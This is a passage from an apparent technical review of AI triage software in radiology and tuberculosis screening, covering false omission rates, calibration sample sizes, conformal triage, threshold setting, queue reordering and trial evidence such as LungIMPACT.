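| Healthy scans cleared | 4,275 | 2,700 |
| False omission rate | 0.12% (1 in 856) | 1.5% (1 in 69) |
| Caseload reduction | 43% | 27% |

A cleared scan at the chest hospital is about 12 times as likely to show disease, and the hospital saves less work. The reason is easier to see in a formula, where P is the prevalence:

diseased / healthy scans among those cleared = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity × P / (1 − P)

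The first fraction depends on the software and its limit, and is 0.022 in both places. P / (1 − P) depends only on the patients, and rises from 0.053 to 0.67 at the chest hospital. To bring its false omission rate down to 0.12% at the same specificity, the chest hospital would need a sensitivity of 99.92%, missing about 3 of its 4,000 diseased scans instead of 40. In practice, it would have to lower the go limit and clear fewer scans. The cost rule leads to the same conclusion, because a scan with a given score is more likely to show disease at the chest hospital.

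The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they often don't. Patients at a chest hospital may have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Patients there without the disease may have scars or other lung problems that raise their scores. Recalculating published figures for the local prevalence is therefore only a first guess.

### When the scores themselves change

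Scores can vary with the X-ray machine and exposure settings because both affect the image. A review by Nguyen and colleagues, described below, lists both among the causes of variable results in tuberculosis software. A software update can also change scores, and films of the kind radiologists used to read may then fall below the go limit.

The same rule can perform differently even on two collections of scans from one hospital. *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that a neuroradiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital wrote by hand. An image classifier gave each slice of a head CT a probability of serious abnormality. The rule labelled a scan high-risk if at least three slices reached 0.9, and low-risk if no more than one slice was above 0.6. Of the scans it labelled high-risk, 92% were abnormal in a set of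 827 consecutive scans, but only 70% were abnormal in a larger collection from the same hospital.

Angelopoulos and colleagues blame a difference in the patients, but the scans were also labeled differently. A senior neuroradiologist examined every scan in the smaller collection. For the larger one, software extracted the diagnoses from routine reports and a neuroradiologist checked the extraction. If the original reader missed a bleed, the scan was probably labeled normal, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been real bleeds.

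### How many scans a limit needs

A department that finds no disease among 100 cleared scans has learned less than it may think. If the true false omission rate is p, the probability of finding no disease among n cleared scans is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

With 100 cleared scans and no misses, the true miss rate could still be 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the department needs about 3,000 cleared scans, all with a verified diagnosis and none with disease. With one miss it needs about 4,700 scans, and with two about 6,300.

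A good system can easily fail this test. If disease is present in 1 in 2,000 of the scans it clears, half the allowed rate, a sample of 3,000 cleared scans has only a 22% chance of containing no disease. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance is only 74%. A department should therefore plan for more than 3,000 scans and decide beforehand how many misses it will allow at each sample size. If it keeps adding scans until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

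At the service for family doctors, the system clears 43% of scans, so collecting 3,000 cleared scans takes about 7,000 scans in total. At 50 scans a day, that takes nearly five months. Stored scans are quicker to collect, provided they come from the current scanners and go through the current software.

The hardest part is verifying the diagnosis. A routine report records only what one radiologist saw. A second expert reading will find more, and a breast screening programme can also check for cancers diagnosed over the following year. A department that checks only the scans with worrying scores learns almost nothing about the ones it wants to clear.

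To be 95% sure that sensitivity is at least 99%, a department needs to test about 300 diseased scans with no misses. At a prevalence of 1%, it would have to collect about 30,000 scans to get that many.

### Conformal triage, step by step

Angelopoulos and colleagues turn this kind of calculation into a procedure for choosing both limits. The procedure is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use a sample of cases with known answers to put a guarantee on a model's output. It does not require retraining the model or knowing how it was built.

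1. The department collects a calibration set of recent local scans with known diagnoses.
2. The software gives each scan one score. For the head CT model, this means combining the probabilities for all the slices.
3. Clinicians set a target error for each group, such as at most 5% diseased scans in the low-risk group and at most 10% healthy scans in the high-risk group. They also choose how certain they want to be of meeting the targets, usually 95%.
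4. To find the go limit, the software starts with a strict limit and raises it in small steps. At each step it counts the diseased scans among those cleared and calculates an upper bound on the false omission rate. It keeps the last limit before the bound goes above the target.
5. It finds the no-go limit in the same way, starting from the highest scores and moving down.
6. Scans between the limits form an uncertain group, which radiologists read as usual.

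The next table is an invented example of the fourth step, with a target of 1%.

| Go limit tried | Scans cleared | Diseased among them | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Within target? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.02 | 400 | 0 | 0% | 0.7% | yes |
| 0.03 | 700 | 2 | 0.3% | 0.9% | yes |
| 0.04 | 900 | 5 | 0.6% | 1.2% | no |

The department would use 0.03. At 0.04 the observed rate is still under 1%, but there are too few scans to rule out a true rate above 1%. Very strict limits also fail because they clear only a handful of scans, so the search has to start at a limit that clears enough scans to pass.

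With 95% probability, the chosen limit keeps the true false omission rate within the target. To get 95% for both limits together, the department allows each one a 2.5% chance of failure. This guarantee applies to the cleared group as a whole, so the rate can still be much higher among older patients or patients from one clinic.

It also depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that future scans resemble the calibration scans so closely that nobody could tell which came first. A new scanner or a new group of patients can break this assumption, and the department then needs a new calibration set.

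The paper is inconsistent about what it guarantees. It formally aims to limit the share of diseased patients who are called low-risk, but its text and results are about the share of patients called low-risk who have disease. In the chest hospital example, the two shares are 1% and 1.5%, respectively. A department that adopts the method has to specify which share it wants to control.

### Results on head CT

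For the main test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 3,000 scans from the larger collection to set the limits and tried them on the rest. A single limit chosen to reach a negative predictive value of 95% gave 233 false positives. Their limits reached the same value with only 8, leaving 14% of scans in the uncertain group. This is a good result for moving urgent scans forward, since radiologists would waste little time on false alarms.

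The results for clearing scans are less encouraging. The researchers aimed for a false omission rate of 5% and tried three ways of combining the slices into one score.

| Way of combining slices | Rest of the larger collection | 827 scans labelled by an expert |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple threshold | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Isotonic regression (a fitted rising curve) | 5.8% | 12.7% |

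Two of the three methods narrowly missed the target even on scans from the same collection. On the scans labelled by an expert, all three missed it, and isotonic regression had more than twice the permitted rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the expert had found kinds of abnormalities that the routine reports were more likely to miss. Some diseased scans in the calibration set had therefore been labelled healthy, which made clearing scans look safer than it was.

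A false omission rate of 5% would be far too high for scans that nobody reads. According to the paper, calibration doesn't need a very large sample unless the targets are strict, but clearing scans requires strict ones. With a target of 1 in 1,000, the 3,000 calibration scans would have been enough only if the system had cleared practically all of them without a miss.

### An audit of the patients who skip review

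Conformal methods can also meet their formal target while clearing many of the patients who most need a doctor. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* how this can happen when disease becomes less common. They audited models that predict whether a patient with lung cancer will die within 24 months. Of the 420 patients used for training, 59.8% had died by then, compared with 22.8% of the 123 patients used for the audit.

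They audited a different method from the one Angelopoulos and colleagues used. For each patient, it produces a set of plausible outcomes, which can contain survival, death, both or neither. If the set contains only survival, the system releases the patient without review. If it contains only death, the system flags the patient as urgent. Patients whose set contains both or neither go to ordinary review. The target was for the set to include the true outcome for 90% of patients.

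Because deaths were rarer in the new group, the researchers first corrected the predictions. They moved every prediction down by the same amount on a log-odds scale:

logit(corrected p) = logit(p) + b

They chose b so that the average prediction matched the death rate in a sample of 31 patients. They used another 31 patients to set the limits and the remaining 61 to test them. The researchers repeated this with 200 random splits, keeping the three groups separate so that they never tested a limit on a patient whose data had helped set it.

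The main results are for a model that used clinical data.

| | Patients needing human review | Sets that include the true outcome | Patients who died but were released |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before correction | 100% | 91.7% | 0% |
| After correction | 42.5% | 91.0% | 39% |

With the correction, the system saved more than half the work but released 39% of the patients who went on to die, which a manager who looked only at the first two columns would miss. That share varied a lot between splits, and in the worst 5% of splits it was at least 77%.

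The 90% target allows this because it applies to all patients together. Up to 10% of them can have the wrong set, and if all those errors fall on the 22.8% who died, then 0.10 / 0.228, or 44%, of the patients who died can have the wrong set. The protection weakens as the disease gets rarer, and at a prevalence of 10% or less, the target can be met even if every patient with the disease has the wrong set.

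Setting a separate limit for patients who died fixed this problem but removed most of the benefit. The system then released only 1.7% of those patients but sent 95.6% of all patients to human review. With a 10% error target, the method needs at least nine deaths in the calibration group to set a limit; otherwise it retains everybody. In 77% of random splits, a group of 31 patients had too few deaths.

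With a 1% error target, the minimum rises to 99 diseased patients. A breast screening programme with a prevalence of 0.76% would need about 13,000 mammograms to find that many, and even then the limit would depend on the one cancer with the lowest score.

More calibration patients would not have fixed this system, which still sent 85% of patients to review when calibrated on 61 patients instead of 31. The models were poor at predicting who would die. With or without the correction, a second model based on measurements from the scans released 41% of the patients who died, so the correction can't be the only cause.

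The audit was small, it tested predictions of death rather than of findings on an image, and all the patients already had cancer, so its 39% can't be used to forecast results in a radiology department. But the same arithmetic applies to any rare disease, which is a good reason to ask vendors what share of diseased patients their system clears, as well as how accurate it is overall and how much work it saves. The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues avoids only part of the problem, because it controls the false omission rate, which can easily be low when disease is rare.

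### Tuberculosis programmes without enough radiologists

Tuberculosis screening already uses software in place of radiologists where radiologists are scarce. This computer-aided detection (CAD) software scores each chest X-ray for signs of tuberculosis. People whose score reaches a threshold give a sample of sputum (mucus from the lungs), usually for a rapid molecular test called Xpert. The others can go home without anyone looking at their X-ray. The threshold works like a go limit, except that a high score leads to a laboratory test instead of a radiologist's review.

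The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) says programmes may use computer-aided detection (CAD) in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, in populations where it recommends tuberculosis screening. This recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence, and WHO (2025) kept it unchanged.

EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reported WHO's announcement in June 2025 that six computer-aided detection (CAD) products had met its performance standards. WHO still doesn't recommend CAD for children under 15, and anyone who screens positive should have a confirmatory test before treatment. The evaluation behind the announcement, in WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), treats screening in the community and screening in health facilities as separate uses. That makes sense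 because people who come to a clinic are more likely to be ill than people screened in the community.

A programme still has to choose a threshold for an approved product. Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review with a co-author at WHO, summarise the procedure WHO advises. A programme first defines whom it will screen and what sensitivity it needs. It then runs a short study on people from its ordinary screening population to check that the proposed threshold reaches that sensitivity and to count the confirmatory tests that would result. It repeats the check after any substantial software update.

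In 2021, WHO's research programme on tropical diseases published *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a toolkit for such studies. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, call it the most rigorous approach available, but say it requires a full research study, which some programmes can't manage.

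### A threshold set by laboratory capacity

Carnimeo and colleagues describe a simpler method from Tondo, a crowded district of Manila where Médecins Sans Frontières screened people using a truck-mounted X-ray machine. Before the software arrived, radiologists referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for an Xpert test. The team then ran the same 641 films through CAD4TB, which scores them from 0 to 100. The 224th highest score was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have referred the same number of people. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.

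The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from the software's referrals, and the truck screened up to 87 people. The programme could therefore refer at most about 35% of them without delaying results. Delays mattered because many people in Tondo move often, and a patient whose result comes late may be hard to find.

After two weeks, the software had referred 33 of 88 people (37.5%), and the team raised the threshold to 28. With so few people, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 27% to 48%, so this was a cautious reaction to limited data. Eight months later, the team raised the threshold again, to 32.

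| Threshold | People screened | Referred by the software | Confirmed cases | Cases per 1,000 screened |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 392 | 49 |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 239 | 42 |

With the higher threshold, the team made about 80 fewer referrals and confirmed 7 fewer cases per 1,000 people screened, or roughly 12 referrals avoided for each case lost. But the team screened different people in the two periods, so the threshold may not explain all of the drop.

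The method is quick and uses data that any programme has, but it doesn't measure how many cases the software misses. It matches the number of people the radiologists referred, who may not be the same people the software refers. The team sensibly tested people below the threshold if they had symptoms such as a long cough, but did not routinely test those with low scores and no symptoms. According to a 2016 national survey that Carnimeo and colleagues cite, 26% of tuberculosis cases in the Philippines had no symptoms.

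A programme can also add laboratory capacity instead of raising its threshold. The Manila project bought two more Xpert machines and hired technicians to run them. A programme that treats laboratory capacity as fixed may accept missing cases that it would have found with another machine.

### The cases below the threshold

A much larger study in Uganda shows how uncertain the number of missed cases can be. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52,835 people screened with portable X-rays and qXR, a product that gives scores from 0 to 1. For most of the study, everyone with a score of at least 0.1 was asked for sputum. The 43,886 people with lower scores had no sputum test, so the researchers had to assume how many of them had tuberculosis.

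| Threshold | Specificity | Sensitivity if 0.1% of low scorers have tuberculosis | Sensitivity if 0.3% do |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 (manufacturer's) | 95% | 79% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 90% | 75% |

In this group, 0.1% would mean about 44 missed cases and 0.3% about 132, compared with the 382 cases the programme confirmed in total. Sung and colleagues think 0.1% is more likely, because another Ugandan study that tested everyone supports it. A programme would have to test thousands of people with nearly normal X-rays to confirm this locally, for the same reason that a department needs thousands of verified cleared scans.

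Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would find 9 to 11 more of every 100 people with tuberculosis. It would also triple referrals, from 5.4% to 16.9% of people screened. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a test and what else the programme could do with the money.

### One score, different risks

The scores are not probabilities. In the Ugandan study, only 24% of people who scored 0.9 or more tested positive. Moving the decimal point also does not convert one product's scores into another's, so Manila's 28 on CAD4TB is not equivalent to 0.28 on qXR.

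Even with one product in one country, the same score can mean different things. Sung and colleagues estimated the score at which 1% or 2% of people would test positive. At 2%, a programme does 50 tests to find one case.

| Group | Score for a 1% risk | Score for a 2% risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.44 | 0.89 |

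The study found tuberculosis in 1.2% of men and 0.3% of women. Older people were nearly three times as likely as younger ones to have an abnormal film, probably because they have more scars and other lung conditions. An older woman's score must therefore be much higher than a younger man's before her risk reaches 2%.

Separate thresholds for the four groups helped less than might be expected from these differences. At the same specificity, sensitivity rose from 75.0% with one threshold to 76.9% with four. Once the thresholds are set, applying them requires no extra data, since every programme records age and sex. But each threshold needs its own evidence, so a hospital that wanted to show a false omission rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of the four groups would need about 12,000 cleared scans instead of 3,000.

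HIV and past tuberculosis cause more serious problems. Some people with HIV have tuberculosis that is hard to see on an X-ray, so the software can give them a low score. People who have had tuberculosis often have scars, which can give them a high score even though they are now well. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews both effects and adds that good overall accuracy doesn't show whether a particular threshold is safe.

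For people with HIV, an override that sends them for a test whatever their score may be safer than a lower threshold, which won't help when the film looks normal. Raising the threshold for people with past tuberculosis would prevent false alarms, but a programme that did this just to save tests could miss people at high risk. In Uganda, people with previous treatment were more likely to test positive, even among those with scores between 0.1 and 0.5.

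Software updates also make the limits harder to set. WHO based its 2021 recommendation on three products, and their makers have since released new versions. After an update, a programme can run its stored films through the new version and find the threshold that results in the same number of referrals as before. This keeps the workload steady, as in Manila, but the new version may miss different patients. The programme can check for this only if it has confirmed diagnoses for the stored films, including those of people with low scores.

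### Local limits for question scores

All these studies used classifiers or other prediction models. For scores built from a language model's answers, the RAISE framework also relies on local testing. Adendorff and colleagues want radiologists to compare results between patient groups, and to repeat the tests when the model or the prevalence changes. But the framework's limits of 70 and 85 don't come from patient data, and Adendorff and colleagues don't specify how many scans a test needs.

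Conformal triage could in principle supply such limits, because it works with any score. But a language model may give different answers for the same scan, so a scan near the go limit could be cleared on one run and retained on the next. Adendorff and colleagues think this makes it impossible to adjust a threshold as one does with a classifier. That seems too pessimistic, because a department can choose settings that reduce the variation, or average several runs, as long as it does the same during calibration and in daily use.

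A question-based score is also easy to change, and each change requires new limits. If a department tries 30 versions of the questions and weights on the same calibration scans and keeps the one that clears the most scans, that version's result may be partly due to luck, and the guarantee no longer holds. The department should choose the questions and the combining rule using one set of scans, then set the limits using scans it has not used before.

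## Moving urgent scans up the reading queue

Changing the order of a queue adds no reading capacity, so if radiologists work at the same speed as before, any time saved on flagged scans is added to the wait for other scans. Reordering helps patients only if the flagged scans are more urgent than the ones they overtake and somebody acts on the earlier reports.

### Who pays for the saved minutes

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, work out this exchange with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In the simplest model from these FDA scientists, scans arrive at random and one radiologist reads them in order of arrival, taking T minutes on average. The traffic intensity, ρ, is the share of the radiologist's capacity that the arriving scans use. The average wait is

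W = T × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Now suppose software flags a share f of the scans. The radiologist reads those first, and even interrupts an unflagged scan to do so. The flagged scans wait only for one another, so the same formula applies with their share of the traffic:

W₊ = T × fρ / (1 − fρ)

If all scans take equally long to read, the average wait over the whole queue stays at W. The unflagged scans therefore have to wait longer:

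W₋ = (W − f × W₊) / (1 − f)

A diseased scan waits W₊ if the software flags it and W₋ if the software misses it. The average wait for diseased scans is sensitivity × W₊ + (1 − sensitivity) × W₋.

The table applies these formulas to an example from Thompson and colleagues, in which 10% of scans show disease and each scan takes 10 minutes to read. With 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity, the software flags 19% of the scans. The third column adds a clinic close to its limit.

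| Average wait in minutes | Quiet clinic (ρ = 0.3) | Busy clinic (ρ = 0.8) | Near the limit (ρ = 0.95) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every scan, without software | 4.3 | 40 | 190 |
| Flagged scans | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Unflagged scans | 5.2 | 49 | 235 |
| All diseased scans | 0.8 | 4.2 | 14 |

In the quiet clinic, the software saves a diseased scan about three minutes, which is unlikely to matter. In the busy one, it saves 36 minutes. The paper gives about two minutes and about an hour, but an hour can't be right for this model because the average wait in the busy clinic is only 40 minutes. The saving shrinks when a second radiologist is on duty, since a radiologist is then more likely to be free when a scan arrives. The saving hardly changes when half of all scans are emergencies that already go ahead of everything else.

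The model leaves out the nights, weekends and backlogs of real departments. If nobody reads scans between midnight and 7 a.m., a scan flagged at 1 a.m. still waits until morning unless the flag also alerts a radiologist.

### A London simulation with waits of several days

Moving urgent scans up the queue can do more good, and more harm, when the queue is longer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* (2019) describes a simulation by a King's College London team, based on adult chest X-rays from two London hospitals. Software extracted findings from the written reports and assigned each X-ray to one of four classes. The team then trained two neural networks to predict the class from the image alone, and simulated the reading queue for 15,887 later X-rays.

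| Class | Actual average delay (days) | Simulated delay with reordering (days) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Critical | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| Urgent | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| Non-urgent | 11.9 | 4.4 |
| Normal | 7.5 | 13.0 |

Normal films waited longer so that the other three classes could be read sooner. That seems worthwhile if they really are normal, though a healthy patient may spend the extra five and a half days worrying. The hospitals also had a lot of room for improvement, since critical films had been waiting longer than normal ones. A department whose staff already pick out the worrying requests by hand would gain less.

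The result comes from historical data, and no patient's film moved in the queue. The labels came from radiologists' reports, so a finding the radiologist missed counted as normal.

### An urgent scan at the back of the queue

In tests, the London system recognised only 65% of critical films as critical. One film it ranked as normal showed consolidation behind the heart. The average wait of 2.7 days for critical films can include long waits for the ones the system missed. If it had also missed 35% of critical films in the simulation, and radiologists had read the rest immediately, the missed ones would have waited 7.7 days on average.

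In the busy clinic from the first table, a diseased scan that the software misses waits 49 minutes instead of 40. The increase is modest, but these missed scans, which are 5% of diseased scans, account for more than half of diseased scans' total waiting time. Once flagged scans move quickly, missing fewer diseased scans is a better way to reduce their average wait than speeding up the flagged ones further.

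A department can limit the damage by raising a scan's priority as it waits, as the London simulation did, or by setting a maximum wait. A Singapore clinic that began using AI triage in January 2025 sets a maximum wait. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* explains that radiologists report a film on the same day if the software flags it as abnormal, and by the next day otherwise. The clinic's doctors can ask for an early report if a film the software classed as normal worries them.

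The maximum wait doesn't remove every risk. Doctors at the clinic may look at a film the AI has labelled normal and decide on treatment before the radiologist's report arrives. If the software has missed something, the patient may already have gone home reassured. This would be less likely if the queue had no AI labels.

### How false flags add up

A system that looks for many findings usually moves a scan forward if any one of them is positive, which amounts to taking the maximum of the finding scores. Each finding then brings its own false alarms. If a system checks n findings, each with specificity s, and the false alarms are independent,

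share of normal scans with at least one flag = 1 − sⁿ

| Findings checked | 95% specificity each | 99% specificity each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 2% |
| 12 | 46% | 11% |
| 26 | 74% | 23% |

With 26 findings at 95% specificity each, three-quarters of normal scans would be flagged. To keep that share at 5%, each finding would need a specificity of 99.8%. False alarms are not fully independent, because a blurred scan or an old scar can set off several at once. The real share would therefore be lower than in the table, though never below the false-alarm rate of the worst single finding.

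Vendors now sell triage software that checks one CT for a dozen or more findings. Even with a specificity of 95% for each finding, the false alarms together could put nearly half of all normal scans in the priority queue. A buyer should ask what share of normal scans receive at least one flag, because this can't be calculated from the separate specificities without knowing how far the false alarms overlap.

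If software in the busy clinic checked for 26 findings, each at 95% specificity, and still caught 95% of diseased scans, it would flag 76% of the list. According to the queue formulas, flagged scans would wait 15 minutes instead of two. A diseased scan that the software missed would wait almost two hours, compared with 40 minutes if the clinic had no software.

The Singapore hospital study by Sridharan and colleagues gives some evidence that disagreements between radiologists and AI can add up across findings. The software looked for ten findings on chest X-rays. Radiologists agreed with it on 78% of films for nodules and 99% for a collapsed lung, with the other findings in between. But they agreed on all ten findings for only 51% of films, and removed at least one AI finding from 47%. Someone had to consider each removed finding, though it wasn't always a false alarm, since the radiologist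 may have been wrong.

That hospital reduced the problem by ranking the findings, and only 28 of the 1,054 films were rated critical. But an enlarged heart or a possible nodule was enough for an urgent rating, so another 42% were urgent, too many for the group to move far up the queue.

### Deciding what counts as urgent

The same hospital had earlier tested its triage software on a much larger scale, with three classes. According to AuntMinnie's *AI performs well triaging lung x-rays in real-world settings*, 43 radiologists approved reports on 20,944 emergency department X-rays between August and December 2023.

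| Class | Share of X-rays | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 28.6% | 89% | 93% |
| Non-urgent | 61.2% | 93% | 91% |
| Urgent | 10.2% | 82% | 99% |

About nine in ten X-rays flagged as urgent would have been urgent, so radiologists could trust the front of this queue. But with a sensitivity of 82%, the software put roughly 400 urgent X-rays in a less urgent class.

The article's headline claim that AI triage could cut turnaround times by 77% has much weaker support. The researchers compared the median time until the software produced a result (8.5 minutes) with the median time until a radiologist approved the report (432 minutes). Because a software result is not a report, this comparison can't show how much sooner radiologists would have read the urgent films.

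Sensitivity and specificity also depend on who decides what is urgent. In *Cross-modal triage network*, Ghulam, Mittal and Ukwatta (2026) trained a model to sort chest X-rays from emergency and intensive care patients into four levels of severity, using the image and the referring doctor's note. To label the training X-rays, they used software to search the radiologists' reports for 14 findings and fixed rules to convert those findings into a severity level. For example, pneumonia or a misplaced tube made an X-ray urgent, and a fracture made it moderate.

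The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. On 100 test films, the model's kappa was 0.88 with the text-derived labels but 0.14 with a radiologist who saw the images without the note or the model's answer. The model ranked 39 films as more severe than the radiologist did and 29 as less severe.

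Much of the disagreement between the model and the radiologist comes from the labels. The radiologist's kappa with them was 0.10, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would also have disagreed with the radiologist. Ghulam and colleagues had only one radiologist, and the uncertainty ranges for both low figures include zero. The missing note may also explain part of the disagreement, since the same shadow can be more worrying in a patient with a fever.

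Another result suggests that the model learned little from the images. On the full test set, a version given only the doctor's note had a kappa of 0.94 with the labels for the 14 findings, compared with 0.45 for a version given only the image. Ghulam and colleagues explain that the notes often name a suspected diagnosis. But doctors' suspicions are often wrong, so such close agreement is hard to explain this way. The notes may contain some of the reports' conclusions.

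The system ranked 29 films in 100 too low. That is worrying even though most disagreements were by one level, which Ghulam and colleagues find reassuring. They conclude that the system needs testing against labels from several radiologists before anyone uses it, and any department considering a severity ranking should ask for the same testing.

### A short priority list can mean missed disease

A priority list may be short because the software failed to flag abnormal scans. In *Clinical utility of foundation models in musculoskeletal MRI for biomarker fidelity*, Hoyer, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a cascade (a series of filters) for knee MRI. Software outlines the bones and cartilage and measures cartilage thickness and bone volume. A first classifier uses these measurements, with the patient's age, sex and weight, to set aside knees that look normal. A second classifier looks for cartilage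 and bone damage in the remaining knees.

Of 930 scans, the cascade forwarded 99 (10.6%) when the second filter was set to 85% specificity and 47 (5.1%) when it was set to 90%. A two-minute check of each forwarded scan would take a radiologist 3.5 or 1.7 hours per 1,000 scans, respectively. All the scans would still get a full reading later, so the cascade can only change the order in which scans are read.

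According to the paper's summary, the cascade reduces the work of checking "while maintaining sensitivity", but the supplementary results don't support this. The first filter caught 42% of abnormal knees. The second had a sensitivity of 25% at the looser setting and 15% at the stricter one. The first filter set aside 577 knees, or 62% of all scans, and its sensitivity and specificity imply that about 470 of them were abnormal. A department that saw only the 5.1% might conclude that few knees needed early attention.

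The reading order hardly matters for most knee scans, because worn cartilage is rarely an emergency. The cascade also doesn't assess the ligaments or the meniscus (the knee's shock-absorbing pad), where a fresh injury might be more urgent.

### How much faster the reports become

*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a systematic review of 38 triage studies. On average, reports came 29.7 minutes sooner for chest diseases, 20.5 for stroke, 12.3 for clots in the lung and 4.3 for bleeding in the brain. Software that reordered the reading list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, whereas software that only showed a notification cut it by 7.6%. A busy radiologist may well ignore a notification, but has to read scans in the order the software sets.

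Results for a single disease can vary widely. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues cite a deployment in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19, a saving over a hundred times the average in the systematic review. The length of the queue could explain much of this difference, because moving a scan up can save hours if it would have waited overnight but almost no time if a radiologist was about to open it.

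Reordering the queue speeds up reporting more for critical scans than for urgent ones. *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* describes a reading test in which the time to report critical chest X-rays fell from 56 minutes to 11, while the time for urgent ones fell only from 35 minutes to 31.

In the Singapore crossover study, the median time from the start of the session to the report without AI was 563 minutes for critical films and 672 for normal ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With AI, it was 19 and 64 minutes. Since the drafting tool sped up reports in every class, the 45-minute gap between critical and normal films is a better guide to the effect of reordering than the fall from 563 to 19 minutes for critical films. Sridharan and colleagues did not measure patient outcomes.

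### Faster reports without faster diagnosis

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) did measure this, in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. Their randomised trial, LungIMPACT, took place at five English NHS trusts and covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors. It used qXR, the software from the Ugandan tuberculosis study. The trial randomly assigned weekdays to AI triage or routine care, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026) reports that radiologists had the AI's results on both kinds of day and only the reading order differed. The trial could therefore isolate the effect of reordering, which the Singapore study could not.

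UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, gives these medians:

| Time from X-ray | AI order | Usual order |
|---|---:|---:|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To an urgent CT for suspected cancer | 6 days | 7 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

Reports came 13 hours sooner with AI triage, but none of the later steps was significantly faster. Stage at diagnosis and the start of treatment were also similar. The average time to CT was 0.97 times the usual time (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02), so a reduction of more than about 7% is unlikely. The wait for a CT can be longer than the wait for a diagnosis because only 558 patients had cancer, and many of the others had less urgent CTs.

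Thirteen hours is about 1% of a 46-day wait, so patients would hardly have noticed even if every later step had happened 13 hours earlier. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, blames the steps after the report, such as contacting the patient and finding a CT appointment. NHS guidance calls for a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but the five trusts did only 477 CTs that quickly.

Disagreements between the software and the radiologist mattered much more than the order of reading, because reading an X-ray sooner does not help if the radiologist then reports it as normal. Among patients with cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 38 days when both called the X-ray abnormal. It was 106 days when the software flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report mentioned no abnormality (53 patients), and 177 days when both missed the cancer.

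Having experts review disagreements between the software and the radiologist might therefore save more time than reordering the queue, but it would take many reviews. The two disagreed on 30% of X-rays, and experts carried out 28,000 reviews of these discrepancies, or about 530 for each of the 53 cancers, although some reviews covered films that only the radiologist had called abnormal.

According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*, Woznitza and colleagues conclude that AI for chest X-rays should not include worklist prioritisation "in this context". But in the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, which announces AI diagnostic tools for all NHS trusts, the head of a lung cancer charity credits the technology with faster X-ray reporting and diagnosis. The LungIMPACT results support the claim about reporting,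 but showed no faster diagnosis from reordering alone.

How much a patient gains from an earlier reading depends on how soon treatment can follow. A patient with suspected lung cancer has weeks of appointments ahead, whereas a hospital can treat a stroke within minutes of finding it. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues cite a study of software that looks for a blocked artery in the brain. With the software, the treatment team learned of the blockage 22 minutes sooner, and doctors began the procedure to remove it 23 minutes sooner. The earlier alert led to earlier treatment because the team was ready to act.

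## Sending mammograms to two readers, one or none

Reordering a queue doesn't reduce how much radiologists have to read. Breast screening programmes can use an AI score to reduce it, because most in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram. They can reserve the second reader for suspicious examinations, or have no radiologist read the low-scoring ones. A large randomised trial supports the first use, but the evidence for the second comes mostly from stored images.

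### What the second reader adds

In double reading, two radiologists judge each mammogram independently. In Norway, each radiologist rates every breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a score of 2 or higher, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. German programmes hold a similar meeting. The programme in Córdoba, in southern Spain, has no such meeting, and either reader can recall a woman, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*.

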